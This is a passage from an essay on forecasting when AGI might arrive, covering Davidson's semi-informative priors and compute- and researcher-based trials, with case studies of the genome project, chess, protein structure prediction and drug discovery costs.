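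The second class is a check on the method. A forecaster who gave every ambitious technology the same generous chance as AGI might predict several revolutions a decade. Half a success among ten technologies over ten years is a rate of 1/200 per technology per year. Davidson's limit on the first trial is looser, presumably because the chance falls with each failure and most of these fields had already been failing for some time. If he expected only a quarter of a success, that limit would be 1/300.

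The third class puts a number on the common objection that AGI is unlikely because it would change so much and such changes are rare. AGI can't be more likely in a given year than a transformative development of any kind, so the frequency of those developments sets a ceiling on its annual probability. Davidson assumes that the chance of such a development in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, because otherwise thousands of years of slow progress would make the ceiling far too low. The resulting ceiling of 1/130 is very rough, because it rests on only two cases, possibly neither as large as AGI.

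The data are best for mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts collected notable ones without selecting them for difficulty and recorded how long each took to resolve. An open conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year. Used as AGI's first-trial probability, that rate gives a 4% chance by 2036, as of the end of 2026. Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. An academic who reviewed his report thought the data were more relevant than Davidson did, because they show how often breakthroughs happen.

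Davidson settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, without using a formula to combine the four classes. He says someone else could reasonably differ by a factor of three in either direction.

The fourteen declared goals listed earlier suggest a figure higher than 1/300. By the Kaplan–Meier estimate, 43% of them had been reached after 25 years, and Davidson's formula gives the same percentage if *N* is about 34. With that *N*, AGI would have a 9% chance, as of the end of 2026, of arriving by 2036, more than three times the chance with *N* = 300. The formula fits the later record less well. It predicts about two successes in the combined 147 years of work on these goals after each one's 25th year. There were none, though the formula gives that outcome a 14% chance. Since the fourteen goals are a hand-picked list of well-known cases, they are better evidence that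 1/300 may be too low than that 1/34 is right.

### Goals with several parts

The formula implies that AGI was more likely to arrive in the first year of work than in any later year, which is wrong. One way to correct this is to treat AGI as a goal with several parts. Like a cure for cancer, it would be complete only when the hardest part was done. Davidson gives each part its own semi-informative prior, assumes that the parts are independent, and multiplies their probabilities.

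Suppose AGI needs two breakthroughs, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100. After a century each has a 50% chance of having happened, so there is a 25% chance that both have. A single goal with *N* = 300 also has a 25% chance after a century, but its probability rises at a different rate along the way. The chance that both breakthroughs had happened was 15.4% by the end of 2020 and would be 20.0% by the end of 2036. If AGI had not arrived by the first date, the chance that it arrives by the second is 4.6/84.6, or 5.4%, compared with 4.2% for a single goal. With a hundred breakthroughs it is 6.9%. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the chance that it arrives by the end of 2036 is 3.4% with two breakthroughs and 2.6% with a single goal.

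A harder-looking goal comes out as more likely because the comparison holds the chance of success in the first century fixed, so any probability the model removes from the 1950s and 1960s has to be added to later years. Davidson thinks this is legitimate, since he had already allowed for AGI's many parts when he chose a value as low as 1/300. A forecaster who had not should first lower the hundred-year figure, which might lower her final answer.

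The result also depends on not knowing how many parts are left, because the chance of AGI would drop sharply if a forecaster knew that several were still unsolved. When Davidson applies Laplace's rule to each part, starting in 1956, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% with one part left in 2020, 4% with two, 0.8% with three and 0.03% with five. The chance over longer periods falls more slowly, and with three parts left it is still 22% by 2120.

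These low figures depend heavily on the assumption that the parts are independent. Even if researchers had solved 997 of 1,000 parts, the model would estimate the chance of solving each of the last three only from the decades of failure on that part. This assumption fits cancer better than AI if one general method has solved most of AI's parts so far. The several-parts model should therefore lower a forecast less if today's failures share a cause.

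Davidson also tried a version in which the steps have to happen one after another. With ten steps, the yearly chance stays low for longer and overtakes the simple model's after about fifty years. From then on the two agree to within a factor of about two, again if nobody knows how many steps remain.

### If AGI is impossible

All of these models assume that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying. A forecaster can drop that assumption by assigning some probability to AGI being impossible to build, and raising that probability slightly after each failure.

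Suppose she starts with 20% on impossibility and 80% on the model with *N* = 300. The chance of 64 years of failure was 82% if AGI is possible and 100% if it is impossible, so by the end of 2020 the weight on impossibility has risen to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82), or 23%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 3.2%, down from 4.2% with no weight on impossibility. By the end of 2026 the weight is 24% and the chance by 2036 is 2.0%.

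Davidson's results for other starting values show an odd effect.

| First-trial probability | By 2036, if AGI is certainly possible | By 2036, with 20% initially on impossibility | Weight on impossibility in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.9% | 37% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |

A forecaster who expected AGI to be easy ends up giving it a lower chance than one who thought it moderately hard, because the failure surprises her so much that she comes to suspect AGI can't be built. With Laplace's rule, the same calculation gives a 94% probability that AGI is impossible and only about a 1% probability of AGI by 2036. Davidson treats this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20, and a weaker reason to keep it below 1/100.

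The impossibility weight also helps Davidson answer the objection that his method would make any far-fetched goal look likely. People tried for centuries to turn lead into gold, and careless use of the formula could turn those years into a respectable chance of success by 2036. For alchemy, Davidson would use a much earlier start date, a lower first-trial probability and a higher weight on impossibility, and he would note that almost nobody is working on it. In his central estimate for AGI, he puts only 10% on impossibility, partly because the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist.

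The central estimate, as of the end of 2020, is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. It is higher than the 4% estimate based on calendar years alone because it also includes trials based on research and computation, both of which were growing quickly.

### Objections to the model

Davidson accepts that AGI does not really have the same chance of arriving every year, and he offers three responses. A forecaster who thinks AGI had no chance in the first decade can move the start date, for example to 1966. She can use the several-parts model, in which the yearly chance starts low, rises and then slowly falls. Or she can drop the idea of trials and treat the formula as a probability distribution over how long AGI might take. He argues that any other reasonable distribution with the same initial pessimism and a similar response to failure would change the chance by 2036 by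 less than a factor of two. For example, a model that does not update on failure gives 5.2% instead of 4.2%. He admits that this argument is not conclusive.

The reviewer who valued the data on conjectures thought changes over time deserved more attention. A government might turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from getting AGI first. Either event would change the chance of success, and nobody can list all such events in advance. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, the inputs would also need resetting after each one.

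A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on the web forum LessWrong objected that a "first trial" is not a clear-cut thing with a sensible probability, let alone one that bears on all later trials, and called the resulting prior "useless". The objection is right about 1956, when ten people planning a summer workshop had no measurable chance of building AGI. But the first-trial probability is only a convenient way of writing down a judgement about a longer period, such as a 25% chance in the first century. It is still reasonable to doubt that anyone can make that judgement, since Davidson's own range for it runs from about 9% to 50%.

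In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, the economist Robin Hanson (2020) made the related complaint that it is hard to see what the result depends on. He contrasted papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers that make readers dig for them. Davidson's conclusion does list the inputs that matter most, and he published a tool that lets readers enter their own.

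The reviewer who worried about changes over time also objected to reducing so much uncertainty to one number, and would not have bet money on it. A probability of 50% can describe a coin known to be fair or a coin we know nothing about, and the two may call for different decisions. He would keep a set of forecasts, each with its own weight, and choose the action that minimizes the worst-case regret.

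Davidson's reply gives an example in which this matters. Suppose preparing for AGI is worth 3 if it is near and nothing if it is far away, while not preparing is worth 1 in either case. Of five equally credible forecasts, one has AGI near and four have it far off. On average, preparing is worth 0.6 and not preparing is worth 1, so a forecaster who maximises the average does not prepare. But preparing can turn out worse than the alternative by at most 1, while not preparing can turn out worse by 2, so a cautious planner who wants to limit her largest possible regret prepares. A regulator who sees a 3% chance of AGI by 2036 may therefore have good reason to act, depending on how much she distrusts that figure.

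The method is also insensitive to how AGI is defined. Davidson concedes that his judgements might not change if the definition became slightly easier or harder to meet. In the AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, the dates differ by decades depending on how the question is worded.

### Blindness to progress

The most serious limitation is that Davidson deliberately excludes evidence about what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what experts think. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only a yearly report on the number of researchers, the amount of computation and whether AGI has arrived. The calendar-year model uses only the last item.

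In 2021 Tom Davidson thought the forecasts were too high for the next few years, because AI systems could not run a company or do scientific research and did not seem likely to soon. When he ruled out AGI before the end of 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%. He expected expert surveys to raise the estimate.

Recent progress shows the drawback of this restriction. Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2026, AI companies went from systems that wrote passable paragraphs to ones that handle hours of professional programming. In the model with *N* = 300, these years count only as six more failures, which lower the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370, just as they would have if AI research had stood still.

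Davidson says the method is of little use where people can measure how far they have come and how fast they are moving. It would be a poor way to forecast when the number of transistors on a chip will pass some threshold, for example, because that number has grown at a fairly steady rate for decades. METR's chart of the length of tasks AI can complete looks like a similar measure, but nobody knows what length would amount to AGI. A forecaster has little need for a prior based on past failures if she thinks she can estimate that threshold, but should give the prior more weight if she thinks nobody can. She would then still need to decide whether a year of AI research in 2026 counts for more than a year in 1966.

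## Goals whose inputs became exponentially cheaper: genomes, proteins and chess

In September 2001, laboratories funded by the American government could sequence a human genome for about $95 million. By May 2022, the cost had fallen to $562. A year of work on a goal that depended on reading DNA therefore had a far better chance of success in 2022 than in 2001, and a forecast that weighted the two years equally would have been badly wrong.

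Several declared goals have depended mainly on one input whose price fell by a fairly steady percentage each year. Forecasters can calculate when such a goal will be met if they know how much of the input it needs, how much they can buy now, and how fast that amount is growing.

### The threshold formula

Suppose a goal needs an amount *R* of some input, the present budget buys an amount *A*, and what the budget buys grows at a continuous rate *g* per year. After *t* years the budget buys *A*·e^(*gt*), which equals *R* when

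*t* = ln(*R*/*A*) / *g*

If the price of an input halves every two years, a fixed budget buys twice as much of it every two years. A goal that needs a thousand times more than the budget now buys is then about ten doublings, or twenty years, away. If the budget also doubles every two years, the two rates add and the wait falls to about ten years.

The table gives the wait for different shortfalls.

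| Amount needed, relative to what the budget buys now | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year | Fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000 times | 20 years | 10 years | 4.3 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 40 years | 20 years | 8.6 years |

The bottom row is the useful one when nobody knows *R*. Suppose serious estimates of the amount needed range from what the budget buys today to a million times as much. That range leaves the date uncertain by about 40 years if the amount the budget buys doubles every two years, and by under nine years if it grows fivefold a year.

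If the forecaster thinks each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain the threshold, the chance of success in the first year is 2.5% at the slower rate and 12% at the faster one. The yearly chance then rises, because each failed year rules out part of the range. At the slower rate it reaches 5% after twenty years. In Davidson's formula, each failure instead lowers the chance for the following year. The difference arises because the forecaster assumes that some amount of the input within the range will be enough. If she doubts this, she should treat a long run of failures as evidence that the threshold lies outside the range.

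### The human genome

The Human Genome Project is the best case for the formula because its organisers could calculate how much sequencing they needed. A human genome has about three billion letters, and chemists could already read them a few hundred at a time.

Wetterstrand and LoTempio report in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that in 1985 sequencing the human genome was expected to cost about $100 million over ten to twenty years. In 1988 the National Academy of Sciences proposed spending $200 million a year for fifteen years, a total of $3 billion, or roughly a dollar per letter of the genome. The estimate had grown thirtyfold before the work began.

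The first plan for the Human Genome Project, in April 1990, covered five of an expected fifteen years, according to the *Human Genome Project Timeline* from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). Progress was faster than expected, and *Research Goals*, from the Department of Energy, which shared responsibility for the project, reports that officials revised the plan in 1993. The project produced a rough draft in June 2000, a year ahead of schedule, and finished in April 2003, two and a half years early. It cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, according to NHGRI, compared with the $3 billion that officials had described to Congress.

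Besides cheaper sequencing, higher spending and a race with a private company helped the project finish early. The institute's yearly spending on sequencing rose from $23 million in 1996 to $199 million in 2002. In May 1998 the founders of the company, soon named Celera, said they would sequence the genome within three years, and that October the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003.

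The 2003 sequence covered over 90% of the genome, which was as much as the technology of the time allowed, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*. Most of the missing DNA consisted of long repetitive stretches. The project read fragments of about 500 letters, and a fragment from a repetitive stretch could belong in many places. In 2022 the international Telomere-to-Telomere consortium published a gapless sequence of every chromosome except the Y, which followed in 2023. The consortium used newer machines that read fragments thousands of letters long.

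The price of sequencing fell nearly 100,000-fold between 2003 and 2022, but sequencing more short fragments would not have closed the gaps in the 2003 sequence. The 1990 plan called for all 3.2 billion letters, so completing it literally took over thirty years instead of thirteen. Most people accept the 2003 date, which is reasonable because the result was good enough for nearly everything biologists wanted to do with it.

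### The thousand-dollar genome

With one genome finished, the institute began in 2004 to fund technology intended to sequence a person's genome for $1,000. This is a strict test of the formula, because the threshold was known exactly and the institute published the cost every few months. The table shows what a forecaster would have predicted at each of three dates by extending the recent trend, based on Wetterstrand and LoTempio's figures.

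| Forecast made in | Cost of a genome then | Average fall per year, and period used | Predicted date for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | $18.5 million | 41%, since 2001 | 2023 |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | 35%, since 2001 | 2028 |
| January 2012 | $7,666 | 80%, since October 2007 | 2013 |

The cost of sequencing a human genome first fell below $1,000 in November 2019. The three forecasts missed by three to nine years, two too late and one too early, only because the rate of decline changed. In January 2008 the institute's laboratories began reporting costs from a new generation of machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments at once. For the next four years the price fell about fivefold a year. The decline then slowed to about 22% a year, with a sudden drop in 2015 when another new machine arrived.

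A forecaster who knew in 2007 that the new sequencing machines were coming would have predicted prices better than by extrapolating the trend, but this required knowing details of the technology, which the outside view leaves out. The price of sequencing halved about every fourteen months on average from 2001 to 2022, but that average doesn't match the rate in any of the three phases.

The curve also leaves out the costs of quality control, assembling fragments into a finished sequence and developing new methods. For most of the period, the institute calculated the price of a genome from the cost per million letters, while its laboratories were often sequencing something else. A cheap genome also depends on the expensive first one, because the software places each short fragment by comparing it with the reference sequence. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that "the $1000 genome is really the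 $1000 alignment". The official series ends in 2022. According to Front Line Genomics, a trade publication, the manufacturer Illumina claimed in 2024 that it could sequence a genome for as little as $200.

### Chess and the speed of search

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. In 1967 MacHack became the first program to play in a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four against amateurs. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in May 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

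A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then evaluates the positions it reaches. If each side has ten plausible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. Looking one move further multiplies the work by ten and makes the program somewhat stronger.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured the relationship between computing power and chess strength using 31 results from programs between 1957 and 2019. They measured strength in Elo ratings, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three-quarters of the available game points. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. Computing power grew by 38% a year and ratings by about 38 points a year, so exponential growth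 in computing power produced roughly linear progress.

The threshold formula would have given Simon and Newell a much better forecast than their intuition did. MacHack's rating was around 1,500 and Kasparov's around 2,800. At 242 points per tenfold increase, closing the gap of 1,300 points takes 5.4 such increases, and at 38% growth a year each takes about seven years. Counting from 1967, this puts the win over Kasparov in 2005, eight years after it happened. IBM beat the trend partly by spending more, on hundreds of specialised chess processors. The calculation relies on hindsight, because the slope comes from data that include Deep Blue. However, Deep Blue's designers had worked out a similar slope, 200 points per tenfold increase, when deciding how much hardware they needed to beat Kasparov.

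Better programs also reduced the computing power needed. According to a later experiment that Thompson and colleagues cite, a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer would have played at Kasparov's level several years before Deep Blue did. The threshold therefore fell as programs improved, just as the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell on the same assumed hardware. If methods keep improving at a steady rate, that rate can be added to *g*.

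This also makes it hard to say how much of the progress came from hardware. In Thompson and colleagues' data, computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in chess ratings, but programs and computers improved over the same decades, so some of that 88% is probably due to better programs. Thompson and colleagues respond that engineers in these fields have tested the effect of computing power directly, by giving the same program more time and finding that it does better.

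In the board game Go, computing power accounts for only 49% of the variation in performance. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, but it took nineteen. By the paper's rough estimate, AlphaGo had about 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power when it beat Lee Sedol in 2016, because its chips were a hundred times better and it used 75 times as many processors. If chips doubled in power every two years, better chips alone would have taken 26 years to provide that increase. Go also needed new ideas, including a way of sampling possible continuations that programmers introduced in 2006 and neural networks that learned to judge positions. Hut was wrong mainly because he could not have known about these ideas.

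Linear gains from exponential inputs are common outside games too. The American weather service increased its computing power nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, or about a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in computing power. Progress of this kind nearly stops when the input stops getting cheaper, because each further third of a degree takes ten times as much computing power as the last.

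### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the sequence of amino acids, but finding the shape by experiment can take years. By 2020, researchers had been trying to calculate the shape from the sequence for half a century.

In the early 1990s some groups announced that they had predicted the shapes of proteins, but it turned out that they already knew those shapes. To prevent this, John Moult and other scientists set up a contest in 1994 called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years, competitors predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have not yet published, and assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results without knowing who made each prediction.

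Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were assessors in the 2020 contest, describe the results in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). The usual score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the predicted chain lies close to its true position. A random guess scores about 20, a model with the right overall shape about 50, and one as accurate as an experiment above 95. The table gives results for the hardest proteins, those with no known relative whose structure could be copied.

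| Contest | Results on the hardest proteins |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Essentially random |
| 1996 | Slightly better than random |
| 2002 to 2016 | Almost no overall progress; best scores about 40 |
| 2018 | Best scores over 60 |
| 2020, AlphaFold 2 | Usually above 80 |
| 2020, next-best models | Below 60 |

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all the proteins in the contest. One assessor remarked that its makers had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues could check, because they had spent almost ten years failing to work out the shape of one protein from their own X-ray measurements, so nobody could have looked up the answer. They entered the protein in the contest, and AlphaFold 2's prediction was good enough for them to work out its shape.

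Computing power cannot have been the main obstacle while progress stalled. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the same money bought over a hundred times as much in 2016 as in 2002. Thompson and colleagues found that scores rose 6.7 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. That would imply a gain of about 14 points over that period, but contest scores barely rose.

The same slope gives a rough idea of how much computing power contributed afterwards. Best scores on the hardest proteins rose by about 40 points from 2016 to 2020. At 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computing power, that gain would have needed a million times as much. By the paper's estimate, the amount used grew about fourfold a year, or some 250-fold over the four years, enough to explain about 16 of the 40 points. Even the 16-point figure is shaky, because the slope is based on five programs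 and the ones that used more computing power were also better designed. The sample was that small because almost none of the roughly 200 publications the researchers checked had reported the computing power used.

Data mattered at least as much. AlphaFold 2 learned from protein shapes that experimenters had determined over decades, at a cost of billions of dollars in public money. It also needed the sequences of related proteins, which cheaper DNA sequencing helped provide. If two positions in a protein touch, a mutation at one often goes with a compensating mutation at the other, so comparing many related sequences can suggest which positions are in contact.

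Scientists had known of this idea since the first contests but could not make it work, because two positions can vary together without touching. Around 2010 they found a statistical method that separates direct contacts from indirect ones by considering all the pairs at once. In 2017 researchers showed that neural networks could extract much better contact maps, even from small families, and most of the leading groups used such networks in 2018. DeepMind then redesigned the whole system as a single network that went from sequence to finished shape, with every part learning from errors in the final result.

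The inputs got cheaper for fifteen years before anyone had a method that could use them well. A forecaster who extrapolated the contest scores in 2016 would have concluded that the problem was decades from a solution, if it had one. Someone who looked instead at the amount of sequence data and computing power would have been more hopeful, but could not have known how much was enough.

Lupas and colleagues consider structure prediction solved for most single proteins, but not the wider problem of how proteins fold, move and interact. Scores have since levelled off near the top of the scale. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, a report on the 2024 contest, found a small improvement between 2020 and 2022 and almost none after that, which is consistent with predictions already matching experiments about as closely as they can.

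### Cheaper inputs, dearer drugs

Drug companies use DNA sequencing, protein structures, computers, and machines that automatically test huge numbers of chemicals. All of these became cheaper by orders of magnitude in the second half of the twentieth century. But in 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues pointed out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. By 2010 a dollar of research contributed about a hundredth as much to new drugs as in 1950.

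Part of the explanation is that the work was limited by things other than the inputs that became cheap. If screening and sequencing make up a tenth of the cost of a drug, making both free saves only a tenth. That doesn't explain why the total cost rose so much. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* attributes much of the rise to past success. A new drug has to improve on all the old ones, which become cheap when their patents expire. Generic drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% now. Companies therefore move on to diseases that have resisted treatment, such as advanced Alzheimer's. In terms of the formula, the amount of input needed grew faster than its price fell.

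Scannell's other main explanation concerns the tests companies run before trying a drug on people. About 90% of drugs that reach human trials fail, although nearly all looked promising in mice or cells. A test's predictive validity is the correlation between its ranking of drugs and their ranking in patients. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview with Lubroth, he says that raising this correlation by 0.1 can help as much as screening a hundred times as many chemicals.

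A slightly more accurate test can help as much as screening a hundred times as many chemicals. Suppose a laboratory test has a correlation of 0.4 with the benefit to patients, both follow a normal distribution, and a company picks the highest scorer out of 10,000 chemicals. On average the top score is 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected benefit is 0.4 × 3.85, or 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Screening a million chemicals raises the top score only to 4.86 and the expected benefit to 1.9. Keeping to 10,000 chemicals and raising the correlation to 0.5 also gives 1.9. A hundredfold increase in cheap screening adds little because the test predicts benefit poorly, so the extra chemicals mostly produce higher scores rather than better drugs.

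Better tests are hard to fund because once a company shows that a new approach works in patients, its competitors can copy the target without paying for the test that found it. Scannell notes that around 1,500 cancer drugs were in human trials in 2018 based on laboratory models that nearly everyone involved thought inadequate.

In newer data, the decline has stopped, but there has been little recovery. In his essay, Scannell described a modest rise in drugs per dollar after 2010, and more recently he told Lubroth that the figure had "bumped around flat". Annual approvals have grown. Charles River, which runs laboratory tests for drug makers, lists 20 new drugs in 2005 and 46 in 2025. But many recent drugs are for rare diseases, so each one helps fewer people. *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*, by the consulting firm Deloitte, puts the average cost of bringing a late-stage drug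 from discovery to launch at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025, for the large companies it follows.

AlphaFold 2 has not obviously changed this. Predicting a protein's shape was a goal in itself in the CASP contests, but for a drug company the shape is one more input that has become nearly free. Scannell expects AI in general to help with chemistry, which was already becoming easier, and to help less with choosing what to test in patients, where reliable data are scarce.

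### When a cheap input is decisive

When the human genome was finished depended mainly on sequencing, because scientists already had a method that produced more of the genome with more sequencing, and little else was holding up the work. Protein structure prediction had no such method until about 2017. Drug discovery had methods of a sort, but it was held back by the difficulty of knowing which drugs would work in people.

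A rough estimate of the threshold can be enough, because when an input grows fast, a tenfold error shifts the forecast by a few years at most. Chess programmers had only a rough idea of theirs. It matters more that the input's price keeps falling until the threshold is reached, and the thousand-dollar genome shows that the price may not fall at a steady rate. The goal must also stay fixed, as a chess champion's rating roughly did and the standard for a new drug did not.

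For AGI, the obvious cheap input is the computation used in training, which has been growing several-fold a year. If AGI lacks only computation, a millionfold uncertainty about how much it needs makes the arrival date uncertain by only about a decade, and a long history of failure with tiny computers is little evidence about the next ten years. If AGI also lacks a method, protein prediction is the better guide, because it stood still for a long time and was then solved suddenly, when hardly anyone expected it. People who expect AGI soon can answer that the missing method has already arrived with the transformer, and that AI is now where protein prediction was in 2018. Measuring how fast computation grows can't settle whether they are right.

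AI developers choose between training methods largely by benchmark scores, much as drug companies choose between chemicals by results in mice. If a benchmark is only loosely related to useful work, using more computation will mostly produce models that are good at the benchmark. The gap Naam reports between benchmark results and companies' own tasks would then be the first sign of this problem. AI developers get faster feedback than fusion researchers, which helps here too, because customers soon find out where a model fails.

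## Counting effort instead of years

AI research used far more people and computers in 2026 than in 1966, but a forecaster who counts calendar years treats the two years as equal attempts. Davidson therefore ran his model with two other kinds of trial. One is a 1% rise in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, and the other is a 1% rise in the largest number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) yet used to train a single AI system. Both inputs were growing quickly, so both changes raised his forecast. The table gives his chances of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020.

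| One trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 25% |

### Why a trial is a percentage

The percentages come from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In Davidson's version, the level of AI technology, *K*, rises at the rate

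d*K*/d*t* = *δ* · *L* · *K*^φ

where *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If it is positive, each discovery makes the next one easier. If it is negative, researchers find the easy ideas first and progress gets harder.

Adding up this growth over time gives *K* = *c* · *E*^(1/(1 − φ)), where *E* is the total number of researcher-years so far and *c* is another constant. If φ is 0.5, *K* grows with the square of *E*, so 1% more researcher-years raises the level of technology by 2%. This is true whether the field has a thousand researcher-years behind it or a million.

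The formula requires φ to be below 1, and the evidence suggests that it is. The number of researchers grew exponentially through the twentieth century, while technology improved at a roughly constant rate. If φ were 1, that rate would have risen with the number of researchers.

Davidson also has to assume that each 1% rise in the level of technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He admits that this is debatable, but he assumes it because he can't tell, even to within several factors of ten, how much effort AGI needs.

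The obvious alternative is to count every researcher-year as one trial. In a field that grows exponentially, the last few years then contain a large share of all trials so far. This concentrates the probability of AGI in a narrow period, so that AGI might look much more likely after 50 years of research than after 30 or 70. Also, after a thousand years of growing effort and failure, the chance of success in the next year would be as high as ever. Davidson rejects this approach for both reasons.

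### Counting researchers

The new trials also need a first-trial probability. Davidson derives it from the calendar-year model by assuming that a typical research field grows 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. If AI had grown at that rate, counting researcher-years would give the same forecast as counting calendar years. AI grew faster, so each calendar year contains more trials than it would in a typical field.

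A convenient unit of effort is the typical year, the amount by which a field growing at 4.3% a year increases its total effort in one year. Davidson doesn't use this unit, but it closely reproduces his results. At his preferred growth rate for AI, 11%, a calendar year equals about 2.5 typical years, so the 64 years to 2020 count as 159 typical years and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. With *N* = 300, meaning a first-trial probability of 1/300, his formula gives 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%.

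The estimate that the number of AI researchers grew by 11% a year is uncertain because nobody had counted them consistently over the whole period. It is based on the growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over twenty years. Attendance at the largest conferences grew by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018, while one count of AI publications grew by only 3% a year in the decade to 2019. Using 21% would raise the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 11%, and using 3% would lower it to 3%. The growth rate for a typical field is also uncertain. If it were 8.6%, near the top of the range for individual fields, AI's growth would be less exceptional and the chance by 2036 would be 5%.

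If the number of researchers has kept growing at 11%, recalculating from the end of 2026 gives a 5% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 2.6% when counting calendar years. But Davidson's figures for researcher growth cover only humans, and it is no longer clear who counts as a researcher. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. If such tools doubled each researcher's work, a calendar year would at first count as nearly five typical years instead of 2.5.

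### Why more trials also count against AGI

A faster-growing field will make more attempts in the future, but it has also made more in the past, and all of those failed. The table shows new calculations from Davidson's formula that multiply the number of trials in every year, past and future, and keep *N* = 300.

| Trials per calendar year | Chance of AGI by 2020, as seen from 1956 | Chance by 2036, given none by 2020 |
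|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 4.2% |
| 2.5 | 35% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 52% | 11% |
| 10 | 68% | 15% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 20% |

Assuming ten trials a year instead of one multiplies the forecast by only about 3.5, because the failure to build AGI before 2020 becomes much more surprising. Someone who had expected AGI by 2020 with 68% confidence has to conclude that AGI is harder than she thought. With unlimited trials, her first guess no longer matters, and the forecast is 20%, the same as Laplace's rule gives.

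The same failure affects how much weight each kind of trial deserves. A forecaster who gave the three equal weight in 1956 should have given calendar years somewhat more by 2020, because the absence of AGI was least surprising when trials were counted in years. Under the central settings, her weights in 2020 would have been about 40% on years, 31% on researchers and 29% on compute.

Two of Davidson's other inputs also matter more when there are many trials. Halving the number of virtual successes, which makes the forecast respond more strongly to failure, cuts the researcher-based figure from 7.9% to 5.8%, but the calendar-year figure only from 4.2% to 3.6%. A forecaster who thinks that work before 2000 had no real chance can start the count in 2000, which removes most of the failures but keeps the recent growth in effort, and raises the high researcher-based estimate from 15% to 25%.

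### Counting compute

Training compute has grown much faster than the number of researchers, because chips have become cheaper and companies have spent more on them. To convert compute growth into typical years, Davidson needed to know how many doublings of compute are worth one doubling of researcher-years. OpenAI had found that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, 44-fold in seven years, which is equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of compute. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period. Davidson used five doublings of compute per doubling of researcher-years, while noting that research contributes in other ways, which would make the true number higher.

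The starting point was the compute that a dollar could buy in 1956. Starting from $100 instead would add only about two percentage points to the forecast, according to a note in Open Philanthropy's older copy of the report. The end point was the compute used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost about $4.6 million. For 2036 he assumed that compute would be a hundred times cheaper and that the largest training run would cost either $100 million or $100 billion.

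He also tried three estimates based on the human brain. His colleague Joe Carlsmith's median estimate is that matching the brain would take about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

- **Lifetime.** Thirty years of brain activity comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP. This model gives AGI an even chance by the time a training run uses that much, counting from 1956.
- **Evolution.** Another colleague, Ajeya Cotra, estimated that the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. This model gives AGI an even chance by that point. It ignores everything below 10²¹ FLOP, about two weeks of brain activity, on the view that developers would need to run an AGI for at least that long to test it.
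- **Even spread.** This model puts 80% of the probability between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, divided equally among the twenty tenfold steps in that range, and 20% beyond it.

Statisticians call the even spread log-uniform. It works like the earlier threshold forecasts for cheaper inputs, so the chance that the next step succeeds rises with each failed step.

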